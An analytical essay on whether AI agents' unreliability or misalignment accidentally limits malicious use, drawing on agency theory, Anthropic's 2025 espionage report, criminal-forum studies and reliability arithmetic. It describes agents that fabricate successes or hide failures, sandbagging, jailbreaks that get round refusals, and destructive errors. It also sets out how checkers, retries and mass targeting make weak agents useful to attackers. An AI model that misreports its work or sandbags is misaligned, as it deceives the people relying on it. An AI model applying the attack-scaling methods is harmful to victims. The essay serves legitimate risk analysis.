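# Do unreliable or misaligned AI agents limit misuse by malicious people?

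## How an AI agent can fail a malicious user

An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions with software tools over many steps. It uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, with added components that *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) groups into planning, memory and tool use. The agent breaks a large task into smaller ones, stores what it will need later, and uses outside software such as search engines, company databases and payment services. The user sets a goal and leaves most of the steps to the agent.

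A chatbot can tell a criminal how to run a phishing campaign, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up their passwords, but Kolt points out that an agent can run the campaign for them. This is misuse, meaning harm that happens because a person directs an AI system to cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that incidents of misuse are increasing as agents spread.

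Agents also make mistakes, which experts usually treat as a separate risk from misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has one heading for malicious use and another for malfunctions, which include fabricated information and flawed code. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, draw a similar line between the "errant tool", which exceeds its user's wishes, and the "bad tool", which lets bad people carry out their plans faster and on a larger scale. One of their examples of an errant tool is a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. Neither classification has an obvious place for an agent that malfunctions while helping someone commit a crime. Such a malfunction fails the attacker, but whether it helps the victim is an open question.

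### Why delegation raises two questions

The words "principal" and "agent" come from law and economics. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts widely treat as authoritative, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. DeMott and Tan (2025), who also cover English law, add the agent's power to change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract. Economists use the words more loosely. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) require only that one person engage another to perform a service and let them make some of the decisions.

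Kolt reports that most lawyers think a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, but the vocabulary is still useful for describing who works for whom. Here, a "principal" or "operator" is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. A malicious principal is one who uses an agent to harm others unlawfully.

Anyone who delegates a task has to ask whether the agent is able and loyal. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989) describes a problem with each, using economists' terms. "Adverse selection" is the misrepresentation of ability. For example, a research scientist may claim experience in a specialty that the employer cannot judge. "Moral hazard" is a lack of effort, as when the scientist works on a private project on company time and the research is too complex for management to notice. Both problems depend on the principal, the person delegating, being unable to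 check easily. Eisenhardt observes that if the two parties want the same thing, the agent will behave as the principal would like whether or not anyone is watching. Even then, the agent may lack the ability to do the task well.

Agency law requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that the agent must also act with the "care, competence, and diligence" normal for such work.

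AI agents seem to lack ability in much the same way human agents do, but their disloyalty is different. Kolt found limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, yet many cases in which they fail to act in their users' interests. This can happen without a bribe, because training rewards whatever its graders approve of, and falsely reporting success may win approval more easily than admitting failure.

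A malicious user also lacks the usual remedies when an AI agent fails. Human agents behave partly because they fear lawsuits and lost income. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that liability cannot deter an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A criminal could hardly sue anyway, since an agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. The user can only check the agent's work, which takes time and skill.

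Cheong and colleagues stress that several parties shape an AI agent's behaviour: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds the agent around it, and the user. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which Riedl and Desai discuss, ranks the platform's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. An agent that turns a criminal away may therefore be faithfully serving its maker or operator.

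### Three ways to fail an extortionist

Suppose an extortionist tells an agent to break into a company's network, copy the files the company would pay most to keep private, and rank them by how much damage publishing them would do. She plans to demand payment as soon as the agent reports back, and to show sample files only if the company asks for proof.

In one version, the agent gets in, mistakes an archive of old marketing brochures for the finance folder, and copies that. This is incompetence, meaning that the agent tries to do the task as asked but fails. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, an account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists some typical forms: agents ran irrelevant commands, lost their place in an operation, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. The report used evidence published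 before December 2025, so the list is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often they occur now. Incompetence can also be intermittent. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 14 leading agents in which an agent that could solve a task often could not solve it consistently across runs.

In another version, the agent can't get past a locked server but reports that it has copied and sorted 4,000 files. This is misalignment towards the operator, meaning the agent pursues something other than what its operator wants. In this case, it tries to look successful.

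An agent can also fail a malicious user by openly refusing a request, because its developer trained the model to do so. Riedl and Desai expect such training to stop many malicious requests, but they say a user can get around it by running a model that never had the training, or by "jailbreaking" the agent with a prompt that gets it to override what it learned.

The openness matters to the definition because an agent that accepted the extortionist's job and then deliberately did it badly would be misleading its operator. It would be misaligned towards her, even if everyone else welcomed the result. Researchers have observed models that do worse in tests than they do elsewhere, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "sandbagging".

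The extortionist also discovers the three failures at different times. She learns of a refusal immediately and can try another tool. She finds the brochures when she opens the folder. She may not learn that the theft was invented until the company asks for proof. Only the refusal is a designed safeguard. When incompetence or misalignment reduces harm, it provides accidental protection.

### False reports and what lies behind them

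Fabrication, in which an agent reports results it did not obtain, can result from incompetence or misalignment. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file it kept between sessions, but the names were still in the text of the current session. Cheong and colleagues attribute the false assurance to the agent's failure to understand its own storage rather than to deliberate deception.

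The extortionist's agent could go wrong in the same way. Its copying command fails halfway, and it misreads the output and reports that the transfer is complete. But if the log shows a clear error message followed by a list of file names that don't exist on the network, misalignment is the better explanation, because the agent is now trying to look as if it has the files rather than trying to get them.

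The most useful evidence is therefore a record of the information the agent had when it wrote its report. The direction of its errors also helps. An agent that merely confuses its facts should sometimes report failure when it has succeeded, so if its only errors are false reports of success, its training probably favours claiming success. This pattern is suggestive at best, because overconfidence would skew errors the same way, and studies reviewed by Cheong and colleagues have found that language models also express high confidence in wrong answers.

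An experiment can provide better evidence. Researchers can give the agent the same task with and without a checker. If it makes more false reports when nobody checks, that points to misalignment. It also points to misalignment if the agent reports its failures correctly as soon as the instructions make clear that failure is an acceptable answer, because it could evidently recognize those failures all along.

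Asking the agent to explain itself helps least. In one experiment that Cheong and colleagues cite, irrelevant features of the prompt, such as the position of the correct option in the worked examples, swayed the models' answers, but the models gave plausible reasons that never mentioned those features. According to Kolt, what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that knowledge accurately are open scientific questions. Many individual incidents will stay unclassified, especially when only the attacker saw the log.

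Whether the agent was unreliable or misaligned makes no difference to the company on the day of the attack, but it matters for predicting what comes next. A more skilled agent should act on the wrong folder less often, but it won't necessarily report honestly on what it did.

### What a failure does to the attack

A failure can have four effects on misuse, and sometimes has several at once:

- The attack stops. The extortionist has only brochures, sees nothing in them to threaten anyone with, and gives up.
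- The attack costs more. She has to open the folders herself, run the agent again, or pay someone who knows the network.
- The attacker loses her cover. The agent uploads the files to a storage account in her own name, and investigators find it.
- The harm changes or grows. The agent deletes the finance folder while trying to copy it, and the company has no backup.

Economists call this extra cost an agency cost. Jensen and Meckling divide agency costs into what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing its good conduct, and a "residual loss", which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal. An AI agent has nothing of its own to put up as a guarantee, so the extortionist's agency costs are the monitoring and the residual loss, which here is the ransom that a better agent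 would have earned her.

However, residual loss measures only what the principal loses, which is why the fourth effect protects nobody. When an attack stops, costs more or exposes the attacker, she loses the loot, profit or freedom she needs to continue. When the agent wipes the finance folder, she may lose her ransom, but the company also loses its records, so the two losses rise together. Cheong and colleagues cite an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. An extortionist whose agent did the same would put the company's mail out of action and gain nothing. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* points out that agency law concerns three players: the principal, the agent and the third party who deals with them. In a crime, the third party is the victim, whose losses are the ones to count.

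Even an invented theft can do damage. The company that receives the extortionist's demand does not know that her agent made up the 4,000 files, so it may hire investigators, warn its customers, or even pay. Refusal does the least harm of these failures, provided that the agent refuses at the start. If it refuses to sort the files after it has already copied them, the extortionist still has them.

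### When a failure meaningfully limits misuse

An agent's failures meaningfully limit misuse if they result in less total harm than a reliable agent would have allowed. A reliable agent here is competent and intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, whatever that is. Counting failed attempts is not enough to determine whether total harm is lower, as some invented figures illustrate.

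Suppose an extortionist uses a reliable agent to attack 100 companies. Their defences stop half of the attacks, and the other 50 cost the victims $100,000 each, or $5 million in all. An unreliable agent succeeds only a quarter of the time, so if she still stops at 100 companies, the harm falls to $2.5 million. But attempts with an agent are cheap, so she may go on to attack 200. She then has 50 successes, and the victims lose the same $5 million. If one in ten of the 150 failed attacks destroys data worth $200,000, those 15 accidents add $3 million, bringing the total to $8 million, more than the reliable agent caused.

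Exposure can have an equally large effect in the opposite direction. If the agent's carelessness leads the police to the user after 20 attempts, about five will have succeeded, causing $500,000 in harm plus any damage from the failed attempts. An arrest also prevents attacks that a failed attempt would only delay.

This test compares an unreliable agent with a reliable one, not with having no agent. An unreliable agent may cause less harm than a reliable one and still cause far more than the extortionist could by hand. The test also measures only misuse. The errors that thwart the extortionist also spoil honest users' work, so agents could easily pass the test without giving anyone a good reason to keep them unreliable.

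Nobody can observe the attack that a reliable agent would have carried out, so comparing it with what happened always involves some inference. The most informative facts are what the attacker did after the failure (tried again, switched tools, gave up or got caught) and what harm the failure itself did to the people targeted.

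## The view that unreliable agents hold misuse back

In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, caught hackers using its coding agent to break into organisations' networks. It believes the Chinese state sponsored them. The agent did most of the work, but it sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks", because the hackers had to check the agent's claims.

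That judgement is the best-known support for the idea that unreliability meaningfully limits misuse, but Anthropic does not hold that view. It concluded from the same campaign that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had dropped substantially, and that less experienced groups could now potentially attack on this scale. An obstacle to fully autonomous attacks does not rule out attacks that people supervise.

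### The sceptics

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated what the agent did for the hackers. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who wrote, "This Anthropic thing is a marketing stunt." TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". In his own experience, models responded with flattery, obstruction and invented facts, and he saw no reason why they would work better for criminals.

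*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, comes closest to stating this view outright. It concludes that independent researchers have found agents relatively ineffective for automating cyberattacks, and conventional methods at least as dangerous. It also notes that the campaign Anthropic reported breached a few of about 30 targets. That success rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of those targets a skilled human team would have breached.

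The sceptics also complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value". The complaint is fair, but it also weakens the case for accidental protection, because outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the agent's fabrications any better than its account of the agent's successes.

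A larger problem is that the sceptics compared attackers who have agents with attackers who have only ordinary hacking tools, and saw little difference. Showing that unreliability limits harm requires comparing unreliable agents with reliable ones. Agents may add little because they make things up, in which case a reliable agent would be more dangerous and the errors are protecting people. But if they add little because ordinary tools already do the job, a reliable agent would add little too. Tentler's complaint about invented facts fits the first explanation. Kevin Beaumont, another sceptic, said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new", which fits the second.

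### The burden of checking

The strongest argument for accidental protection concerns who has to check the agent's work. It runs as follows:

1. An attacker who cannot trust an agent's reports must check them before acting on them.
2. Checking takes the skill that an unskilled attacker hoped to do without.
3. An expert can therefore use the agent as a fast assistant, while a novice cannot tell its good work from its bad.
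4. So agents help least the people whose lack of skill was keeping them out of serious crime.

The best evidence for this view comes from conversations among criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched underground cybercrime forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025, and read more than 3,200 of them closely. Low-skilled users gained little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that already circulate on the forums. One user explained that without a basic grasp of programming "you won't know what part of the code broke". More experienced users saved time, but spent some of it on checking and editing.

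Hughes and colleagues later added posts up to July 2026, a period when forum members widely adopted Claude for coding. Beginners still complained, and getting anything useful out of the tools still took substantial expertise. The pattern therefore continued with models newer than those the sceptics of November 2025 had in mind.

People who do lawful investigative work describe the same burden. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigating people and events from public information, cites a practitioner's guidance that the main new skill for analysts is learning to verify a model's output. Someone who turned to the model because they could not do the analysis would probably lack that skill.

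The forum study is stronger evidence that novices gain little than that unreliability is the reason. Hughes and colleagues also credit the safeguards that AI companies deliberately build into their models, and they stress that most cybercrime already runs on ready-made tools and needs little technical skill. Open forums also reveal little about closed groups, and anyone who has found a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues answer that if the gains were large, a trade in tools and guides would have appeared on the forums by now, as it did with earlier techniques.

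The weakest step in the argument is the claim that checking takes skill. Some results take almost no skill to check. For example, a short program can test whether thousands of stolen passwords work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently Russian state spies, that automated a harder check. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when they did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. When checking is automated like this, an agent can be wrong many times without a person having to notice the errors.

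Checking was also quick for the experts in the 2025 campaign. In one example from Anthropic, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Anthropic does not say how many fabrications got past such reviews, but a professional would probably accept some in return for the time saved.

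Anthropic's later evidence also challenges the conclusion about novices. Its 2026 report says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and its examples include a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI models to attack several victims. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk users are now distinguished from low-risk ones by "orchestration", meaning organising models and tools to carry out an attack together, rather than by technical skill.

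These findings can be reconciled with the forum study because the two looked at different cases. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical, whereas Hughes and colleagues sampled ordinary forum talk. The typical novice may gain almost nothing while a few gain a great deal, and those few could cause much of the harm. Orchestrating agents also takes skill. Someone who can build a loop that automatically tests an agent's work can check that work without learning to do it by hand, but most beginners on the forums do not seem to have reached that point.

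### Why an error costs a criminal more

A company can test new software on a copy of its own systems and ask the supplier for help when something goes wrong. Someone planning a crime has less chance to do either and no realistic way to sue, so the same unreliable agent should be less worth using for them.

Because criminals can't turn to the courts, they are also open to fraud by their own suppliers. Forum users do a busy trade in resold accounts for the main AI services, and Hughes and colleagues saw a notable rise in fake sellers of Claude access during 2026. Criminals do get some support from each other. Hughes and colleagues describe how sellers of hard-to-use hacking tools began to help customers operate them, and eventually sold the tools and the help together as a service. But the company that makes the model will not help an attacker debug an attack, and will close the account if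 it finds out.

Attackers also have a harder time testing. One forum user hesitated to launch an AI-written attack because the only way to learn whether it worked was "the hard way", on real targets. Attackers can test on their own machines, as the Russian group did with its malware, but not inside a network they have never seen. From late 2024, forum users also complained that methods for getting round a model's safeguards usually worked for a week or less, so a set-up that passed its tests might fail before anyone used it.

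The penalty for a mistake matters most. Suppose a user who acts on an agent's report gains *G* if the report is true and loses *L* if it is false, and the report is true with probability *p*. Acting without checking produces a net gain on average only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* must be greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

How reliable an agent must be depends on how much the user loses when it is wrong. In a hypothetical case where a false report wastes an afternoon, and that loss is a quarter of the possible gain, acting on the reports is worthwhile if more than 20% of them are right. If a false report instead leads to an arrest, and that loss is nine times the possible gain, more than 90% must be right. An agent that is right 80% of the time is therefore reliable enough for a user who risks only an afternoon, but one who risks arrest has to check its work or do without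 it.

This reasoning applies only to attackers who have something to lose. Government hackers working from a country that will not extradite them may risk little more than their accounts. Criminals also misjudge their chances, and one who expects never to be caught will act as if *L* were small.

### What covert organisations show

Criminals had trouble with unreliable subordinates long before they had AI agents. *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (Shapiro, 2013) uses economists' theories of delegation, historical cases and terrorists' internal documents to explain how covert groups manage their members. It also examines whether the tools leaders use to control them create weaknesses that governments can exploit.

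Shapiro described the problem more briefly in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (2013), excerpted at length by Boing Boing (2013). The violent recruits a terrorist leader needs tend to be bad at following orders. Some want to make a name for themselves at once, whatever the group's strategy. A terrorist group can't go to court when it is cheated, as a supermarket chain can with a dishonest supplier, so its leaders have to watch their people closely. They keep records of who gets paid, what members are planning and how they spend the money. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, once contacted operatives in Yemen to scold them for buying a new fax machine when the old one still worked.

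These records and messages are dangerous to keep because anyone who captures them can see who belongs to the group and what it plans. The capture of a leader has often led to the collapse of the organisation. A leader who keeps no records is harder to trace but loses control of the money and the attacks, so every covert leader has to trade off secrecy against control.

*Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) treats the same problem as moral hazard. This precedent lends some support to the view that unreliable AI agents hold misuse back, because it suggests that each untrustworthy subordinate causes more trouble for people who work in secret than for honest employers.

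However, terrorist groups' difficulty controlling their operatives has not always protected victims. Shapiro, in *Terrorist Decision-Making*, gives al-Qaeda in Iraq's excessive violence against other Sunni organisations as an example of a group failing to control its operatives. In 2006, the group's violence against civilians helped turn the people of Anbar Province against it. This set the group back, but only after civilians had suffered. David Ervine, a former bomb maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders would have stopped the violence well before the 1994 ceasefire if they had not feared their own members. Shapiro notes that Ervine had an interest in saying so. If Ervine's account is true, a more obedient organisation would have killed fewer people.

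### From recruits to software

Many of these problems disappear when the subordinate is an AI agent. It does not steal from the budget, seek fame or testify in return for a shorter sentence. Its user can shut it down without worrying about how other members of the group will react. An attacker who replaces ten accomplices with software also has ten fewer people who might talk, and managing the accomplices better could not provide the same secrecy.

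Attackers must still supervise the agent because its reports may be false, and supervision still produces records. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the agent kept running notes on the stolen passwords and the progress of each attack, which allowed one operator to take over from another. An attacker who deletes such notes is safer if the police seize the computer, but can no longer use them to check what happened or resume the work. Because the agent's own summaries may be false, a careful attacker will also want the raw output of the tools it used, which makes the archive larger and more revealing.

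The attacker may not control who holds the records. A terrorist leader can choose the courier, but if the model runs on its developer's computers, the attacker's instructions pass through them. Hughes and colleagues note that this gives law enforcement a possible point of surveillance. However, a perfectly reliable agent running on the same computers would leave the same trail, so this protection does not come from unreliability. Unreliability adds protection here only through the extra records that an attacker keeps because the agent makes mistakes.

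An attacker can avoid the developer's computers by using an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so anyone can run it on their own machine. Forum users told each other that such models were slower and less useful and needed expensive hardware. This trade-off between secrecy and efficiency is much like the one Shapiro describes, although it will shrink as open-weight models improve.

### Where the argument is strongest

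Unreliability limits attackers most when they get few attempts. Someone with a grudge against one company may alert it with a clumsy first attack and never get another chance, but a gang that will rob anyone can move on to another target.

An agent's errors also hold misuse back more when they take longer to discover. Attackers find out within seconds if an agent invents a password, but an agent that misreads a thousand stolen documents could mislead them for months. Intelligence work is especially vulnerable to these slow-to-surface errors. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* finds that researchers have studied verification less than any other stage of such work. The survey also cites evidence that models pass political bias into intelligence reports that standard measures of text quality do not detect.

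The operator's lack of skill matters most when feedback is slow and attempts are limited. A novice who gets instant feedback and unlimited attempts can keep trying until something works, without understanding why the earlier attempts failed. An expert with a single attempt and no quick feedback can still read the logs before acting.

The agent's invention of 4,000 stolen files hurts the extortionist most if she is targeting a single company, can't read a server log, and doesn't learn of the error until the company asks for proof. If she could read the log, she would know within minutes that the files didn't exist. One request for proof would also hardly slow her down if she were sending demands to a new company every hour.

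## The view that the protection is weak and fading

An extortionist who can target a new company every hour can tolerate an agent that fails most of the time. Some security researchers think many criminals are in the same position. They expect attackers to check an agent's results automatically, repeat failed attempts cheaply and wait for better models, which would make the agent's errors a temporary inconvenience.

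In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a simple model in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a software flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. If 10% of attempts fail because the language model imagined a flaw that does not exist, the attacker takes in 10% less, because the remaining victims are worth as much as before.

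They tested several such attacks, including a search for passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanner found slightly more than 300 passwords, while a language model found over 600. Nearly a third of what the scanner flagged was wrong, compared with less than 5% for the model. The model cost $60 to $100 to run and the scanner $1.50, but a thief who would accept the scanner's error rate is unlikely to reject the model over a lower one.

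In *The First Agentic Cyberattack Is Here*, Karpf applies similar reasoning to the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. He calls the agent's fabrications "a manageable inconvenience" for the attackers, who only had to double-check its work.

### How errors add up

In the example from Carlini and colleagues, the 10% failure rate applies to whole attacks, so its effect is modest. The same failure rate at every step would make a long attack likely to fail. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, one failure ruins it, and the agent completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*²⁰, which is about 12% when *p* is 90% and about 82% when *p* is 99%.

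Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how many steps an agent can complete. If it must finish the task with probability *s*, the limit is about ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is its reliability at each step. For a 50% chance of success, that is between six and seven steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks small in a single-step test can therefore turn an agent that nearly always fails at an attack into one that usually succeeds.

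Agents also get cheaper over time. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was more precise than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at a hundredth of the price.

### Checking and retrying

An attacker does not have to wait for a more reliable model if software can catch the errors. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and a checker catches 80% of failed steps, never rejects a correct one, and allows one retry. Of every 100 steps, ten fail at first. The checker catches eight of them, and retrying fixes an average of 7.2. This raises the success rate per step from 90% to 97.2%, and the success rate of a 20-step attack from about 12% to about 57%, without changing the model.

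More retries would add little, because the agent never retries the failures that the checker misses. Unlimited retries would raise the attack's overall chance of success only to about 64%. A checker that caught 99% of failures would raise it to about 80% with a single retry, nearly as high as with an agent that completes 99% of steps.

Such checkers suit many parts of a cyberattack. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that success usually produces a clear sign, such as access that the attacker did not have before. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) found that novices are poorly placed to check a model's output for falsehoods, but a program that looks for such a sign can check it for them.

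*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes what an agent can do with a good checker. Heelan asked agents built on two leading models of the time to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. His checker ran each exploit and tested whether it made QuickJS do something normally impossible, such as open a network connection. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios and solved most of the challenges in under an hour. A full-length run cost about $30 with one of the models.

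Heelan concluded that how much hacking a group could do would soon depend on how much computing it could buy, rather than how many hackers it employed. He also warned that the JavaScript software in Chrome or Firefox is at least ten times as complex as QuickJS, so his result does not prove that the agents could have broken it.

Repeated attempts are also cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular let models work much longer than usual on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its longest runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If an attempt at the 20-step attack also cost $10, an agent that succeeded 12% of the time would need roughly $80 per success, far less than most ransoms.

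Attackers can also pay to improve the agent. Wei and colleagues tested an open-weight model on problems from a high-school hacking competition, and it solved them 58% of the time. With less than $36 of computing, they raised its success rate by more than 40% relative to that baseline. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure.

Even without a checker, copies of an agent can vote on what to do. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their system used relatively small models and accepted a move only when it led every alternative by a set number of votes. It completed more than a million moves without an error. By their formula, if each vote is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a three-vote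 lead makes a step about 99.9% reliable. The 20-step attack would then succeed about 97% of the time.

Voting might appeal to an intruder because the copies can vote before anyone touches the target. But the method needs small, well-defined steps, and the model has to propose the right action more often than any other. The puzzle meets both conditions, but an unfamiliar company's network may meet neither.

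### Thirty targets instead of one

An attacker who has no way to check an agent's work can attack more people instead. If an agent has a 12% chance of success against each of 30 targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. On average, three or four attacks succeed.

Criminals who do not care whom they rob can use agents that are too unreliable for most honest work. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) models an agent as having a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. In that model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. By the same formula, a criminal who accepts a 12% success rate can give the agent tasks about 200 times as long as those a business that needs 99% can give it.

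Toby Ord, who wrote the Forethought essay, has since abandoned the constant failure rate because Gus Hamilton found that the chance of failure per minute tends to fall as a task goes on. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents therefore do better on very long tasks than his first model predicted, and worse on short ones. This widens the gap between the criminal and the business, although Ord calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain".

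ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports Google's description of one such indiscriminate attack, in which a criminal used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The agents fixed problems as they arose and collected thousands of logins. In such a campaign, the criminal loses almost nothing when the agents fail to break into a target.

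Mass attacks have usually been crude because tailoring them to each victim takes too much human time. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to change this by reading each victim's files and working out what that person would pay most to keep private. A model searching the Enron emails without human help found that an executive was having an affair with another employee. If they are right, mass attacks, the kind that an agent's errors hinder least, will do more damage to each victim.

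### More attempts, more chances of exposure

Each failed attempt may also expose the attacker. If 5% of failures do so, an agent that fails in 88% of attacks creates a 4.4% risk of exposure per attack, or about 74% over 30 attacks. The table applies the same assumptions to better agents, ignoring the risk of exposure from successful attacks.

| Agent | Chance that one 20-step attack succeeds | Average successes in 30 attacks | Chance of exposure over 30 attacks |
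|---|---|---|---|
| Completes 90% of steps, no checker | 12% | 3.6 | 74% |
| Completes 90% of steps, with the 80% checker and one retry | 57% | 17 | 48% |
| Completes 99% of steps, no checker | 82% | 24.5 | 24% |

A better agent therefore weakens the protection in two ways, because it succeeds more often and exposes its user less often. Even with the worst agent in the table, an attacker who stops after the first success has only about a 27% chance of being exposed before that success. The 74% risk applies to an attacker who makes all 30 attempts.

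The risk of detection may also grow during an attack. Bejtlich (2009) points out in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder, and that this becomes more likely as the intruder spreads to more machines. An unreliable agent that searches server after server for the right folder leaves more signs than one that goes straight to it.

But exposure deters only people who have something to fear from it. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that US federal courts sentenced only 2,590 people for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web between 2014 and 2021. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China. In 2024, US prosecutors indicted Dmitry Khoroshev as the alleged administrator of LockBit, a ransomware group that extracted more than $500 million from its victims, and he is believed to still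 be in Russia. Even with a 74% chance of exposure, someone that hard to arrest may risk little more than having to change servers and accounts.

Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* describes Russia's protection of cybercriminals as conditional and selective. Russian authorities arrested nearly 100 people connected to payment and money-laundering services after Western governments acted against those services, while senior ransomware figures with suspected ties to the security services largely escaped. Police can also hurt a gang whose members they cannot arrest. TechTarget notes that ransom payments to LockBit fell 79% in the months after an international operation dismantled its servers.

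### Which crimes lose the protection first

Wei and colleagues distinguish between settings that an attacker can reset and settings that keep a record of past attempts. An attacker can take apart a copy of a program on a private computer as often as necessary. Some login pages, however, lock an account after several wrong passwords. For settings like that, Wei and colleagues assume the attacker gets one chance.

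Heelan made a similar exception to his forecast. Moving through a live network, keeping access to it and taking data out all involve some trial and error, and one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. He thought he could learn less about this work from his experiments, but that it would be odd if agents that can program and manage computer systems could never do it. He suggested watching for companies that sell agents to run other firms' networks unaided, because that job carries the same risk of an irreversible mistake. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated that job.

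An attacker can rehearse parts of even an attack on a single company. An agent can fail a thousand times at an exploit before anyone at the company could notice, but it then has only one chance against the network. Its unreliability would therefore stop protecting the company's software well before it stopped protecting the network behind it.

Quick feedback matters as much as the number of attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. A single attack can include some steps with quick feedback and others without it. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026), an agent in an attack documented by Sysdig diagnosed a failed login in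 31 seconds but never saved the decryption key.

Accidental protection should therefore disappear first for mass, opportunistic crime with instant feedback, such as stealing logins. It should last longest for single attempts whose results are slow to appear. For example, a spy might have one chance to copy a ministry's files and no quick way to tell whether the agent chose the right ones, so the spy could not retry or correct the choice in time. To have a 95% chance of success in one 20-step attempt, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

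The protection is therefore strongest against some of the people who need agents least. Carlini and colleagues limited their argument to criminals seeking money, because they thought states attacking specific targets already had the resources they needed. An unskilled person with a grudge against one company is an exception, because that person does need an agent.

### What the argument assumes

The prediction that the protection will fade depends on agents becoming more reliable as they become more capable. They might instead learn to solve harder problems but remain erratic on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cites tests in which agents' consistency between runs improved more slowly than their accuracy. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger models were more reliable at each step, but with diminishing returns, and that none was perfect on any non-trivial task. Slow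 improvement would delay the fading but not prevent it, because even small gains in per-step reliability compound over 20 steps.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* examined long tasks and found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors, although models that reason before answering avoided this.

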